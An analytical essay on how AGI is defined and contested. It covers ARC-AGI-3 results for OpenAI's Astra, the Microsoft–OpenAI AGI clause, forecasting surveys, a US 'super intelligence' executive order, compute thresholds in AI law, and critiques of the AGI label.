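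OpenAI had complained about the standard harness before Astra came out. Its *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (July 2026) describes a game in which no leading model on the official leaderboard had got past the first level. GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier OpenAI model, solved all six levels when it could keep its reasoning.

The standard harness is like an exam in which candidates leave the room after every question and may bring back only their notes. This is fair for comparing models with each other, as long as they all use it. TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* criticises reports, including TNW's own, that set Astra's 99.9% beside GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, because Sol's score came from the standard harness. The proper comparison is between Astra's 62.7% on that harness and Sol's 7.8%, which is still a huge improvement. But people who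 play the games don't face this restriction, so the 99.9% seems at least as fair for comparing Astra with humans, provided that the adapter only preserves the model's own work and adds no knowledge of the games.

Neither score shows that Astra is an AGI. TNW reports that OpenAI had concluded it was, but that ARC Prize said it was "not claiming that it is AGI". ARC Prize's co-founder Mike Knoop wrote that "we lack evidence to call this AGI yet".

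Jensen Huang, the chief executive of Nvidia, was less cautious, posting on 6 September that "AGI has arrived." The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus replied that Huang had offered "no evidence and no definitions" and was attempting "a takeover of a scientific question by corporate fiat", according to Forrester's *AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent*. But in a post quoted by gleem in *On Progress Toward AGI*, Marcus called Astra a genuine advance and welcomed its use of symbolic models of the games, which he had long recommended. His objection to Huang is a good one, because nobody can check a claim that something has arrived until someone specifies what it is, but the objection doesn't show that the claim is false.

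### One system, five verdicts

The missing definition can be supplied in five ways.

| Definition | What it measures | What would satisfy it | Astra, on the evidence of September 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **OpenAI's charter** | Economically valuable work | Outperforming humans at most of it, with a high degree of autonomy | Undecided without results across occupations |
| **Levels of AGI** | Performance and breadth at non-physical tasks | For Competent AGI, matching the median skilled adult at most of them | At least Emerging; Competent is undecided without an agreed set of tasks |
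| **Chollet** | Efficiency at learning new skills | Matching human efficiency across the human range of tasks | Strong evidence in unfamiliar games, little outside them |
| **Ten-domain score** | Abilities that psychologists test in people | 100% | Undecided without a score in each domain |
| **Agüera y Arcas and Norvig** | Breadth of topics, tasks and languages | Roughly what the leading models could do in 2023 | Satisfied |

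OpenAI's evidence doesn't show whether Astra meets the charter's definition. OpenAI claims state-of-the-art results in software engineering, science and professional work, but those results compare Astra with other AI systems, and the charter's standard is the people who do the jobs. The charter also doesn't exclude physical work. If building, nursing and cleaning count, a model that works through a computer has to make up for all of them in other kinds of work.

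The best evidence is for Chollet's definition, since Astra used fewer actions than the median human on 96% of levels. But actions within a game are only part of the experience he wants to control for. Prior experience also counts, including a person's lifetime of it and Astra's training, which may have included many similar games. Applying his definition fully would require knowing how much of that training was relevant and testing Astra's learning outside games, for instance in a new language or an unfamiliar office.

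The ten-domain score would be the easiest to settle. In August 2026 the website of Hendrycks and colleagues showed scores only for GPT-4 and GPT-5, which are little help in judging a model released a month later. Long-term storage would be the first domain to check, because the fact that Astra keeps its reasoning during a game doesn't show that it would remember the game the following week.

More evidence could change all five verdicts to "yes", but the definitions would still measure different things. A system that did most paid work very well but had to relearn everything each morning could satisfy the charter and fail the ten-domain test. A system with the memory, senses and general knowledge of a well-educated adult might pass that test and still be unable to do most jobs, because the test leaves out professional know-how. A system that learned quickly but had not yet been taught anything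 could do well by Chollet's standard and badly by all the others.

### Gallie's contested concepts

In 1956 the Scottish philosopher W. B. Gallie argued that some concepts, including art and democracy, are "essentially contested". To call a country a democracy is partly to praise it, and people can differ over how to rank the concept's parts, such as majority rule, equality and participation. Each side knows that others reject its ranking, and the question reopens as new cases arise. Gallie thought such disputes could go on for ever without anyone being confused. He also required the two sides to recognise a shared exemplar, an original achievement that both claim to be carrying on. Without one, they might be using the same word for different things.

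Aguilera Briones (2026), in *Definitional alignment before capability alignment*, applies this idea to AGI. He argues that the term is complex, open to new cases and partly a term of praise, but doesn't settle whether it meets all of Gallie's conditions. Because it meets at least some of these conditions, he predicts that more evidence about what systems can do won't by itself end the disagreement.

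He then applies five families of definition to a typical claim from the debates of 2023 to 2025, that current systems are AGI because they outperform a well-educated adult at many cognitive tasks. The claim can be true if AGI means good performance on a chosen set of tasks. It fails on the ten-domain test and on Chollet's. On DeepMind's levels, the systems rate as "Emerging". Under the economic definition, the claim can't be judged without evidence that AI is replacing workers. He argues that the claim sounds stronger than it is because it uses the ten-domain test's comparison with a well-educated adult without requiring the full range of abilities.

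Aguilera Briones chose, grouped and scored the definitions himself, and says others need to repeat the exercise. One of his verdicts has also quickly become dated. The best entry in a 2025 competition solved only 24% of the puzzles in ARC-AGI-2, the previous benchmark in the series, and he counted that against the claim. Astra's results show that evidence can change a verdict once the definition is fixed, though they don't overturn his argument, which concerned earlier systems.

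The missing exemplar is a bigger problem for the comparison with Gallie than Aguilera Briones allows. The obvious candidate is the human mind, which Hendrycks and colleagues call the only existing example of general intelligence, but LeCun and his co-authors deny that it is general. Agüera y Arcas and Norvig accepted as AGI machines that they admitted were poor at arithmetic and at sticking to facts. Much of the disagreement therefore looks like ordinary ambiguity, which people can clear up by saying which definition they mean. If Huang had said that Astra learns new games with fewer moves than most people, Marcus could have agreed or asked for the data. They might still have argued about whether that deserves the name "AGI", and that is the part of the disagreement that resembles Gallie's disputes over "art".

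### Which differences are about values

That part depends on what people think matters. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues call intelligence a "thick" concept, one that both describes and evaluates, like "healthy". They list choices that people make based on their values when defining AGI, often without acknowledging it, and the five definitions differ on several of these choices.

The charter counts economically valuable work, which excludes raising one's own children. Morris and colleagues want to include whatever people value, even if it is harder to measure. They leave out physical tasks, as do Hendrycks and colleagues, and Blili-Hamelin and colleagues see this as a preference for the mental over the physical. The coffee test, however, requires a physical task. When Agüera y Arcas and Norvig said that language models had the "most important parts" of AGI, they implied that accurate arithmetic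 was less important than translation. None of the five definitions requires the ability to judge which goals are worth having. People who want machines that can object to a bad instruction might find that omission strange.

Other differences in the list are at least partly factual. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues note that it is an empirical question whether a machine needs humanlike processes to do what humans do, and they suggest that a definition should therefore stay neutral about it.

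People's values also affect which definition they choose, but not whether a system meets it. Doctors who set the threshold for high blood pressure weigh the harm of missing an illness against the harm of unnecessary treatment, and reasonable doctors can weigh these differently. Once they have set the threshold, whether a patient's reading is above it doesn't depend on anyone's values. Similarly, people can disagree about whether AGI should require lasting memory and still agree about whether Astra has it.

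### Did the critics move the goalposts?

Hendrycks and colleagues call AGI a "constantly moving goalpost" because the criteria shift whenever machines master something that seemed to need human intellect. Forrester accuses Marcus of moving the goalpost. Marcus co-wrote the ten-domain definition, but after Astra came out he turned to ten requirements from a bet, and Forrester thinks several of these describe superintelligence.

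The early sources don't support the general charge that the standard for AGI has been raised. Minsky's machine of 1970 had to grease a car as well as read Shakespeare, Gubrud's had to be usable in almost any phase of industrial or military operations, and Nilsson's had to do people's jobs. Someone who said in September 2026 that Astra had not yet been shown to be an AGI could have used any of these standards unchanged. In one respect the standard has even become easier to meet, since both *Levels of AGI* and the ten-domain score drop the physical work that Minsky and Gubrud required. Of the early definitions, Astra comes closest to meeting Legg's, which covers the cognitive tasks that people typically do but doesn't specify which tasks or which people.

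Some people have raised the requirements for AGI, however. Hassabis asked for the abilities of Einstein, Picasso and Mozart, which is much more than Legg had asked for. Forrester may also be right about the bet, but Marcus didn't need it, because the definition he signed in 2025 requires a score of 100% and he could have asked for Astra's score instead.

People have replaced tests. In 1950 Alan Turing proposed asking whether a machine could pass for a person in a typed conversation. Morris and colleagues note that language models pass some versions of this test, but that it is insufficient because it often shows how easy people are to fool. Replacing a test for this reason doesn't change the meaning of what it was supposed to measure, just as replacing a thermometer that also responds to humidity doesn't change what "temperature" means.

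ARC-AGI is a harder case. Its designers have replaced the test twice, and Aguilera Briones notes that scores on the first version are not directly comparable with scores on the second. Chollet's definition has stayed the same, so the goal itself has not changed. But if every test is retired once a machine passes it, no machine can ever be shown to meet the definition, and critics are entitled to ask what evidence would be enough. The designers could answer by specifying in advance a set of tests that would suffice.

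### The common core

All five definitions require breadth and measure it against people. They therefore exclude Deep Blue, pocket calculators and search engines, however far each surpasses humans at its own task. A machine that could learn and do everything an able adult can, on its own and at least as well, would be an AGI under all five, whatever weights or values someone chose.

For most of the term's history, the definitions agreed about every real system, because every system failed all of them. Systems like GPT-4 were the first on which they disagreed. GPT-4 counted as AGI for Agüera y Arcas and Norvig, but it scored 27% on the ten-domain test and reached only the lowest level that counts as AI on DeepMind's scale. Astra is much more capable, but its status is still disputed, partly because the definitions differ and partly because nobody can apply three of them without more results.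 The core that the definitions share gives the term a meaning and gives research a direction, since a system that gained a lasting memory or learned to do more jobs would get closer to AGI under at least one definition and further from it under none. But it doesn't provide a date on which everyone would have to agree that AGI had arrived.

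## What happens when contracts, forecasts and governments rely on the words?

Some organizations need to know when AGI has arrived, but its rival definitions don't provide a date. A company may owe its partner money until AGI arrives, a forecasting site has to announce whether a prediction came true, and a regulator has to tell firms whether a rule covers them. They have mostly relied on something easier to check, such as profits, a panel's verdict, a set of exams or the amount of computing that went into a model.

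### A contract that ended at AGI

When Microsoft first invested in OpenAI in 2019, OpenAI announced that it would license some of its "pre-AGI technologies" and that Microsoft would be its preferred partner for selling them. According to Willison's *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause* (2026), under a clause in the agreement Microsoft would lose its commercial rights to OpenAI's technology once OpenAI achieved AGI.

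The contract between Microsoft and OpenAI became public in 2026 as an exhibit in the trial between Elon Musk and Sam Altman. techyes' *Microsoft and OpenAI’s definition of AGI was just revealed* (2026) quotes its definition of AGI as "a highly autonomous system that outperforms humans at most economically valuable work". OpenAI's charter uses nearly the same wording, but says "systems" instead of "a system". A thousand specialised programs that together did most paid work might therefore count as AGI under the charter, while the contract would require a single system to do that work. This difference hardly matters in a mission statement, but in a contract it could decide whether Microsoft kept its rights.

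Fortune (2025) reports that until October 2025, OpenAI alone could decide when it had met the definition of AGI. This was risky for Microsoft because the definition had no agreed test and OpenAI stood to regain its rights by declaring that it had reached AGI.

In 2023 the two companies reportedly added a profit threshold. The Information, a technology news site, described the documents in December 2024, in a passage Willison quotes. OpenAI would achieve AGI only when its systems had "the ability to generate" the maximum profits to which its earliest investors were entitled, about $100 billion. The Decoder noted that this could take many years, because OpenAI was losing money and didn't expect an annual profit until 2029.

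The threshold is a poor definition of AGI, because a company could earn $100 billion from a very good advertising program, and an AGI that its owner gave away would earn nothing. It makes more sense as protection for investors, who would keep their rights until OpenAI was able to pay them everything it owed. It was also less exact than it looked. Accountants can check whether a company has made $100 billion, but judging whether its systems are *able* to make that much requires a forecast about customers, prices and competitors.

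Microsoft (2025) announced new terms in October under which an independent panel of experts would verify any declaration of AGI by OpenAI, and less would depend on the verdict. The companies revised the terms again six months later.

| | October 2025 | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| **Microsoft's licence for models and products** | Until 2032, including models developed after AGI | Until 2032 |
| **Exclusive rights for Microsoft** | Until AGI | The licence is no longer exclusive, and OpenAI can sell its products through any cloud company |
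| **Microsoft's access to confidential research methods** | Until the panel verified AGI or until 2030, whichever came first | Not mentioned in the announcement |
| **OpenAI's payments to Microsoft from its revenue** | Until the panel verified AGI | Until 2030, up to a fixed total |

The panel provided a procedure instead of a definition. Courts do something similar with words such as "reasonable", which judges apply without an exact definition. But judges can consult earlier cases, and no panel had ever ruled on AGI. The Decoder also complained that the companies had not published the panel's criteria or its members' names. Under the announced terms, the panel had nothing to verify until OpenAI declared AGI, so it could reject a premature claim but could not force OpenAI to declare AGI.

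The October agreement did use a measurable quantity, computing power, for one purpose. If Microsoft used OpenAI's technology to develop AGI before OpenAI had declared AGI, Microsoft's models would be subject to computing thresholds set well above what developers used for the leading models of the time. Engineers could measure how much computing a model took, even though nobody could be sure in advance whether it would turn out to be an AGI.

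In February, OpenAI (2026) published a joint statement with Microsoft confirming that the contractual definition of AGI and the process for deciding whether OpenAI had achieved it were unchanged. The new terms that Microsoft (2026) announced in April don't mention AGI and make OpenAI's payments "independent of OpenAI's technology progress". Willison concludes from this phrase that the AGI clause no longer applies. He is probably right about the payments and the licence, but the announcement doesn't settle what happens to the research methods.

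The change may have mattered within months. In September 2026 OpenAI reportedly concluded that GPT-6 Astra was an AGI. Under the October 2025 terms, a formal declaration would have sent the question to the panel, and years of payments would have depended on the answer. Under the April terms, OpenAI pays the same amount whether or not anyone calls Astra an AGI.

Under Amazon's investment in OpenAI, by contrast, reaching AGI may trigger a payment. Reuters' *Amazon's $50 billion OpenAI investment may depend on IPO or AGI* (2026) relays a report that $35 billion would depend on OpenAI either reaching an AGI milestone or moving to list its shares on the stock market. GeekWire found in the companies' filings that a listing would oblige Amazon to pay. The filings mention a second trigger, but the companies redacted its description. GeekWire takes a remark by Altman, "We're not doing new deals that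 stop when AGI gets reached", as a sign that the second trigger isn't AGI.

Altman's remark leaves the matter open, because he was denying that a deal would end at AGI, whereas the reported condition would trigger a payment at AGI. Whatever the milestone is, Amazon would have five business days to pay once OpenAI reached it. That leaves little time to dispute whether a system qualifies, so the lawyers probably wrote down something more definite than "AGI".

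### Forecasts with different finishing lines

Forecasters also need to know what would make their predictions correct. Metaculus, a website where the public makes predictions, has two well-known questions about AGI, each listing the tests a single system would have to pass. The Forecasting Research Institute, which surveys experts and people with good forecasting records, instead asks about AI's performance at work.

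| Forecast in 2026 | What a system has to do | Median date |
|---|---|---|
| **Metaculus, "weakly general AI"** | Pass for a person in a typed conversation, answer common-sense questions about what a pronoun refers to, do well on the mathematics section of an American college entrance exam, and learn the video game *Montezuma's Revenge* from less than 100 hours of play | August 2028 |
| **Metaculus, "first general AI system"** | Pass for a person for two hours while examiners try to expose it, assemble a complicated model car, and score highly on exam questions in many subjects and on programming problems | October 2032 |
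| **Forecasting Research Institute** | Be better than a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation | 2050, among experts |

Lists of tests make it easier to settle a question, but they can delay the answer for reasons unrelated to AI. The first Metaculus question requires a conversation test like the one for the Loebner Prize, a contest that no longer runs. A system might be capable of passing every test on the list while the question stays open because nobody has organised the conversation test. This may be one reason the median forecast for "weakly general" AI was still two years away in July 2026, although Agüera y Arcas and Norvig had been willing to call the models of 2023 AGI.

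Some of the gap between 2032 and 2050 comes from the definitions. Beating nine out of ten accountants, lawyers, translators and other people who work mainly with their minds is much harder than passing four tests. The Forecasting Research Institute also asks whether most of its panel will agree that AGI exists, and people may take years to agree about a system that already meets the standard.

The two dates also mean different things. The 2050 median assumes that AGI arrives before 2100, which the median expert thought had an 80% chance of happening. Someone who held both views would put the chance of AGI by 2050 at

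0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4

For this person, the date by which AGI has a 50% chance of arriving would be some years after 2050. The Metaculus dates aren't conditional on AGI arriving this century, so the gap between comparable dates would be more than 18 years.

Differing definitions can't explain why people who accept the same definition still disagree. In the RAND report *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) find that people with similar training, in the same organisations and looking at the same data, often reach very different conclusions about when AGI will arrive. They disagree about the world, for example about whether developers can keep improving systems by using more computing power. Differing definitions also can't explain why forecasts change while the definition stays the same. Sarma and colleagues report that forecasts on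 questions like those on Metaculus fell from about 50 years away to about five, even where the question required robotics.

It is impossible to tell from these figures how many of the 18 years come from each cause, because different groups answered the two questions. The institute's panel might have given an earlier date than 2032 for the model car, or a much later one. Finding out would require asking similar people about both definitions.

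### Two descriptions, 69 years apart

AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, ran an experiment close to this in 2023. It surveyed 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI venues and randomly gave each of them one of two descriptions. Some estimated when "high-level machine intelligence" would arrive, defined as unaided machines being able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. The others estimated when "full automation of labour" would arrive, defined as machines being able to do every occupation better and more cheaply than human workers. Because of the random assignment, differences between the two groups of researchers are unlikely to explain a large gap in their estimates.

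The descriptions sound much alike, and if anything the first is harder to satisfy. An occupation seems to consist of tasks. If machines can do every task, they can do every occupation, so full automation should be possible no later than high-level machine intelligence:

date of full automation ≤ date of high-level machine intelligence

The researchers' combined forecasts were the other way round, with an even chance of high-level machine intelligence by 2047 but of full automation only by 2116. The dates for a 10% chance were closer together, at 2027 and 2037.

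Sarma and colleagues explain the difference by saying that full automation requires economic deployment as well as capability. This seems to be a mistake, because the survey told people answering either question to think about feasibility, not adoption. Deployment could otherwise explain a long delay, since a firm may take decades to replace its staff with machines that already exist. The RAND researchers acknowledge that language models wrote most of their first draft, with people directing and checking it, and nobody may have caught the error.

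Someone could defend the respondents by arguing that an occupation is more than a set of tasks. A head teacher has to combine hundreds of tasks, decide which ones matter and take responsibility for the result. This might justify a somewhat later date for full automation, but 69 years is a long time to work out how to combine tasks, especially with help from machines that already do each one better than people.

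Only the first question also asked people to assume that scientific work would continue without major disruption, and people who got the second had first estimated dates for particular occupations, such as surgeon. Imagining a machine operating on someone may make full automation seem further away than thinking about "tasks" in the abstract. Some respondents named the year by which there would be a 50% chance, while others gave the chance for a particular year. Sarma and colleagues note that such changes can move an estimate by 10 to 15 years.

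A reasonably clear definition can still fail to produce a stable forecast. The respondents understood "every task" and "every occupation", but they don't seem to have worked out what one implied about the other. A journalist reporting when AI researchers expect AGI could choose 2047 or 2116 from the same survey, and the headline would depend more on that choice than on anything that happened in AI that year. The same group's 2022 survey had put the two dates at 2060 and 2164, so the forecasts moved 13 and 48 years earlier in one year, while the gap between the new dates was 69 years.

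### "Super intelligence" by executive order

Governments can settle the meaning of a word for their own purposes. The United States did so in an unusual way in September 2026, when Donald Trump signed Executive Order 14434, which directs federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" and "SI" in place of "artificial intelligence" and "AI". About a week earlier, when he was already promoting the new name, Croxton (2026) wrote in *'Super Intelligence'* that Trump was trying "to rebrand AI with an existing term of art".

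The order uses the phrase differently from specialists. According to the law firm Arnold & Porter's *What's In A Name?* (2026), "Super Intelligence" for now means the same as "artificial intelligence" in an existing federal statute. That statute covers machine-based systems that make predictions, recommendations or decisions for objectives set by humans. A spam filter fits this description fairly well, and Deep Blue probably does too. A federal agency would now have to call both "super intelligence", although in ordinary use they are standard examples of narrow AI.

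The order's term has a meaning because the statute specifies which systems it covers, but the order leaves agencies without a separate word for what Bostrom described. IANS's *Trump, tech giants sign ‘super intelligence’ accord* reports that Trump said at the signing event that "whoever wins super intelligence wins". Under the official definition, even a spam filter counts as super intelligence, so every country that has one already has super intelligence, and the race has no identifiable end.

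The order gave the president's science adviser 60 days to propose a new federal definition, which only Congress could make law. The order doesn't bind companies or the public, as Hindustan Times' *Trump's safety accord says it's 'super intelligence', not AI* points out. But in late November Trump wrote that the head of the Securities and Exchange Commission, the American financial regulator, would soon make the term "super intelligence" mandatory because "he likes ACCURACY in language!", according to the Russian state outlet Sputnik's *Trump Says Term 'Super Intelligence' Will Be Mandatory for Use in US* (2026).

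On the day Trump signed the order, he and leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia also signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. It is one page long and not legally enforceable, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*. The companies promise to monitor their models, have an internal team check the controls, bring in an outside auditor and put an independent board committee in charge of oversight.

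These promises apply to "frontier" models, a loose term for the most advanced models of the day. None of the promises depends on whether a model is superintelligent, so replacing "super intelligence" in the title with "AI" would not change what any company has to do. It is harder to settle how auditors will judge whether the controls work, and Business Standard's *US AI accord* reports that the accord specifies no single testing method. The companies are to meet regularly and develop standards, and those standards will matter more than a definition of superintelligence would have.

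The United States and China have shown that governments can cooperate without agreeing on the name. After Trump met Xi Jinping in September 2026, the American side announced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue". China's statement called the same talks the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue", although Beijing said it valued Washington's use of the other term. Diplomats can discuss an accident involving an AI system under either title. But a treaty limiting "super intelligence" would cause problems if one side meant Bostrom's machine and the other meant any AI system, including a spam filter.

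### Counting operations

Laws that impose duties on AI developers usually rely on measurable thresholds rather than the terms AGI or ASI. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model has "high-impact capabilities" if its training used more than 10^25 arithmetic operations. California's 2025 law on frontier AI sets its threshold at 10^26 operations and places its heaviest duties on developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue.

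Engineers can estimate the number of operations before they start. For the usual kind of language model, a common approximation is

operations ≈ 6 × N × D

N is the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the model), and D is the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) in its training text. A model with 400 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens takes about 3.6 × 10^25 operations to train, which is above the European threshold but below the Californian one. Two engineers would get the same answer even if they disagreed about whether the model is intelligent.

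The count of training operations leaves out everything that developers do to make a model more capable without more training. Astra did far better on ARC-AGI-3 with one harness than with the other, although the count was the same for both runs. As training methods improve, developers can also reach a given level of ability with fewer operations, so a fixed threshold will miss models as capable as those that once exceeded it. A revenue threshold spares small firms from rules they could hardly afford to follow, but it might also exempt a well-funded start-up that trains a very capable system before it has anything to sell.

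The European law allows for some of these errors. It is meant to cover models with high-impact capabilities, and a model above the threshold is only presumed to have them. Its developer can argue that it doesn't, and the European Commission can designate a model below the threshold that does. This brings back some of the argument that the threshold was meant to avoid, but only about models whose developers or regulators think the count is misleading.

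### Prohibiting something that nobody has built

A ban on superintelligence can't avoid the word so easily. In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with the risks of powerful technology, published a statement calling for a prohibition on developing superintelligence. The prohibition would last until there was strong public support and broad scientific consensus that developers could build superintelligence safely and controllably. The statement describes superintelligence as AI that can "significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks".

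This is close to Bostrom's definition, and "significantly" and "essentially all" are as vague as his "much" and "practically every". The wording is precise enough for a public appeal, because someone deciding whether to sign only needs to know roughly what kind of machine the campaigners want to stop.

A law would need more than this definition, partly because the definition describes what a finished system can do, while the statement calls for a prohibition on development. A laboratory would have to know before training a model whether it would outperform everyone at nearly everything. Developers can't predict this reliably, and testing the finished model would come too late to prevent its development.

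American politicians who want to act on this concern have also used a numerical threshold. Landes's *Congresswoman Calls for AI Superintelligence Ban as Democrats Prepare to Take Control* describes a call by Representative Yassamin Ansari for a pause on advanced AI and a permanent ban on ASI. The call is backed by companion bills that Bernie Sanders introduced in the Senate and Greg Casar in the House. They would pause systems trained with more than 10^25 operations until a federal review process was in place, with penalties of up to 20 years in prison. People facing a sentence like that need to be able to tell beforehand whether they are breaking the law, and the phrase "significantly outperform" wouldn't let them.

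The bills use the same threshold as the European rules, but a developer whose model is wrongly caught by it in Europe has only some extra duties, which it can contest. Under a pause, the developer couldn't proceed at all. The 400-billion-parameter model in the example would exceed the limit, though hardly anyone would expect it to outperform all humans at essentially everything. Raising the limit would spare such models, but would make it more likely that a more efficient and far more capable one fell below it.

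### What a substitute gains and leaves out

People with opposed interests can accept a date, a sum of money or a count of operations without first agreeing about intelligence, and neither side can easily change the answer afterwards. But they may give up the purpose of the term they replace, as the Microsoft agreement shows. The original clause seems to have served OpenAI's stated mission, that AGI should benefit all of humanity, by limiting one investor's control over AGI. The new dates give both companies certainty about the payments and the licence but do not serve that mission. If OpenAI builds a system in 2028 that meets every definition of AGI anyone has proposed, Microsoft will still have the right to use it until 2032.

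## What do the labels do for the projects that carry them?

People use "AGI" and "ASI" partly to attract researchers and investors to a laboratory. A company can replace "AGI" with a date in a contract, but a date won't help it recruit or raise money. The labels can work well for these purposes without describing an outcome, but people then risk mistaking a project's name for a description of what it has achieved.

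### A program called "UNDERSTAND"

In *Artificial intelligence meets natural stupidity*, Drew McDermott (1976) complained that AI researchers named parts of their programs after the human abilities they hoped to reproduce. Melanie Mitchell's *Why AI is Harder Than We Think* (2021) quotes his example of a researcher who calls the main loop of a program "UNDERSTAND". By choosing that name, the researcher assumes what they are supposed to show. McDermott advised calling the loop "G0034" instead, and then trying to convince someone that G0034 does some part of understanding. Renaming the loop would not change how the program runs, so if the program seemed less impressive afterward, the difference came from the name.

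McDermott called such names "wishful mnemonics" and thought they were most likely to mislead the researchers who chose them. According to Ireson-Paine's later summary, also titled *Artificial Intelligence Meets Natural Stupidity*, McDermott admitted to making the mistakes he ridiculed. Another of these mistakes was acting as though finding the faults in version one of a program were as good as having written version two. He ended by saying that people in other fields probably had equally bad faults.

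Mitchell finds the same habit in the names of tests. When programs outscored people on tests such as the "General Language Understanding Evaluation", a headline said that a Microsoft model had beaten humans at understanding language. But the tests covered only a narrow set of exercises, and a machine could get some of them right by exploiting statistical patterns in the questions.

Most people use "AGI" for a machine they hope to build, so it isn't quite the same sort of name. Nobody is misled when a council calls a planned bridge "the new bridge". McDermott's warning applies when people use the name for present work, as in "AGI team" or "a step towards AGI". We could rename the team "G0034" and ask its members what they have built and what they are trying to build. If they can answer, "AGI" was a convenient abbreviation; otherwise, they were relying on the name.

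### Insiders and everyone else

Joanna Bryson, a professor of ethics and technology who worked in AI when "AGI" was catching on, told Scientific American that the term was "a pejorative". In her view, it arbitrarily divided researchers into those whose work counted as meaningful and those who were supposedly wasting their time on small problems. She points out that work on many of those problems, such as teaching computers to play games, later helped the whole field.

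Mitchell gives a kinder account in the same article. Some researchers thought projects like Deep Blue had distracted their colleagues from the original aim of building broadly capable machines, and they used "AGI" to return to it. Both accounts can be true, because a name that marks its supporters' work as special also implies that other work lacks something. Goertzel and Pennachin had rejected "strong AI" because it made other people's work sound weak, but "AGI" made that work sound narrow. Bryson and Mitchell are both giving their impressions of a period, and neither shows how many people changed their research because of the word.

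The people who adopted the name soon had their own conference. Goertzel recalls that he and Gubrud, who lived near each other in Maryland, first met at the second one. They came to the same event because of the name, though Goertzel wanted to build AGI and Gubrud had warned about it.

Many campaigns work like this. Shopkeepers who want more parking and residents who want less traffic can both join "Save Our Town Centre", print posters together and raise money. They may not discover that they disagree until the council asks what to do with the car park. The name attracts more supporters than either plan would alone, partly by postponing that question.

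People also drop a name when it stops helping them. In 1984 McDermott imagined a collapse in funding after which "everybody hurriedly changes the names of their research projects". A collapse came roughly five years later, and when Mitchell finished her doctorate in 1990, people advised her to leave "artificial intelligence" off her job applications. According to AAAI (2025), a report by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, even many machine learning researchers avoided the phrase before the recent successes of neural networks. They did the same kind of work but called it statistics.

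### Six traps

In *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* (2025), Blili-Hamelin, Graziul and colleagues make the most detailed case that the label does harm. They describe six "traps" that stop researchers from choosing good goals. They claim that talk of AGI makes these traps worse, not that it created them.

People fall into the "illusion of consensus" when they share a word, assume they share a goal, and so never discuss what the goal should be. Eryk Salvaggio (2025), a co-author of the paper, illustrates this in *Most Researchers Do Not Believe AGI Is Imminent* with a conversation between the journalist Ezra Klein and Ben Buchanan, a former White House adviser on AI. They began with a machine that does anything a person can do at a computer, only better, then moved to "extraordinarily capable" systems, and ended with systems that can replace people in mentally demanding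 jobs. Salvaggio says that calculators and automated telephone switchboards could meet the last description. This trap has the best evidence of the six, since anyone can compare the published definitions. It is also the easiest to escape, because people can simply say which definition they mean.

"Supercharging bad science" starts with a goal so vague that no experiment could count against it. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues mention researchers who took a model's ability to link particular objects with a wider visual scene as evidence of "imagination", without checking whether that ability had much to do with human imagination. They also think researchers confuse engineering with science. Salvaggio gives the example of a bridge, which can carry traffic without confirming a theory that bridges understand gravity.

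A third confusion is between exploring data and testing a prediction. Suppose a team changes a model in a way that makes no real difference and then runs 40 tests, each with a 5% chance of showing an improvement by luck. The number of false improvements it should expect is

40 × 0.05 = 2

If the team had predicted better arithmetic, readers could look at the arithmetic score and ignore the rest, whereas a prediction of "progress towards AGI" would let the team present any two improvements as a success. But psychologists and medical researchers have had serious trouble with findings of this kind, and they weren't pursuing AGI. Showing that the label makes the problem worse would require comparing papers that invoke AGI with similar papers that don't, and Blili-Hamelin and colleagues offer no such comparison.

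The paper uses "presuming value-neutrality" to mean treating a decision about what matters as if it were purely technical. One of its examples is Legg and Hutter's universal measure of intelligence. Another comes from psychology, where two researchers recommended a purely statistical definition of intelligence because cultures define it differently. That definition would give every culture the same answer, but someone still has to decide which tests go into the statistics.

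In a "goal lottery", luck or money leads people to adopt a goal that lacks enough scientific, practical or social merit. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues say that neural networks revived in the 2010s partly because chips that do many calculations at once had become widely available. They think OpenAI's economic definition of AGI reflects commercial incentives too much, and they are wary even of Chollet's ARC tests, because media attention encourages teams to chase the top score. But luck and money don't make a goal bad. A vaccine developed for profit may still be well worth having. So showing that AGI is a goal lottery requires a separate argument that AGI lacks merit.

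"Generality debt" takes its name from technical debt, the programmers' term for shortcuts that save time now and cause extra work later. A developer who promises a general tool can put off deciding what it is for, who needs it and how to test it. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues list eight things that "general" can mean in machine learning, including handling many tasks, unfamiliar data and several kinds of input. Salvaggio gives the example of people who accept higher energy use now in the hope that AGI will work out how to address climate change. This is a real drawback of the label, because "the system will be able to do it" can sound like an answer to almost any question about a plan. But general tools don't have to create this debt. The makers of early computers couldn't list every future use, but they could specify which operations their machines performed and how fast.

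The last trap is "normalized exclusion", or leaving people out of decisions about research that will affect them. Salvaggio notes that labour unions have had little say about AGI, although most versions of the goal would transform work. The paper also attributes exclusion to the cost of computing, which few universities can afford, and to a habit of ignoring experts in the fields that AI is supposed to take over. One of its examples is image-recognition software that mistook Black people for gorillas. That was a terrible failure, but the software was narrow, and its makers could have left the same people out without ever mentioning AGI.

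### Would a better definition help?

Blili-Hamelin and colleagues recommend that researchers describe their goals very specifically, that the field pursue many goals by many routes, and that more communities and disciplines help choose those goals. Pursuing many goals might mean dividing computing power more evenly instead of using most of it for AGI.

They then consider the reply that AGI would be a good goal if people defined it better. They accept that Morris and colleagues' levels reduce some of the problems, and can't rule out that other proposals might too. They would still give up the goal, for three reasons. People usually want AGI to be a single vision for the whole field, which conflicts with having many specific goals. The word has so much cultural significance that it would encourage hype however carefully researchers defined it. And people who pursue one grand goal tend to forget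 the needs of those the technology is for.

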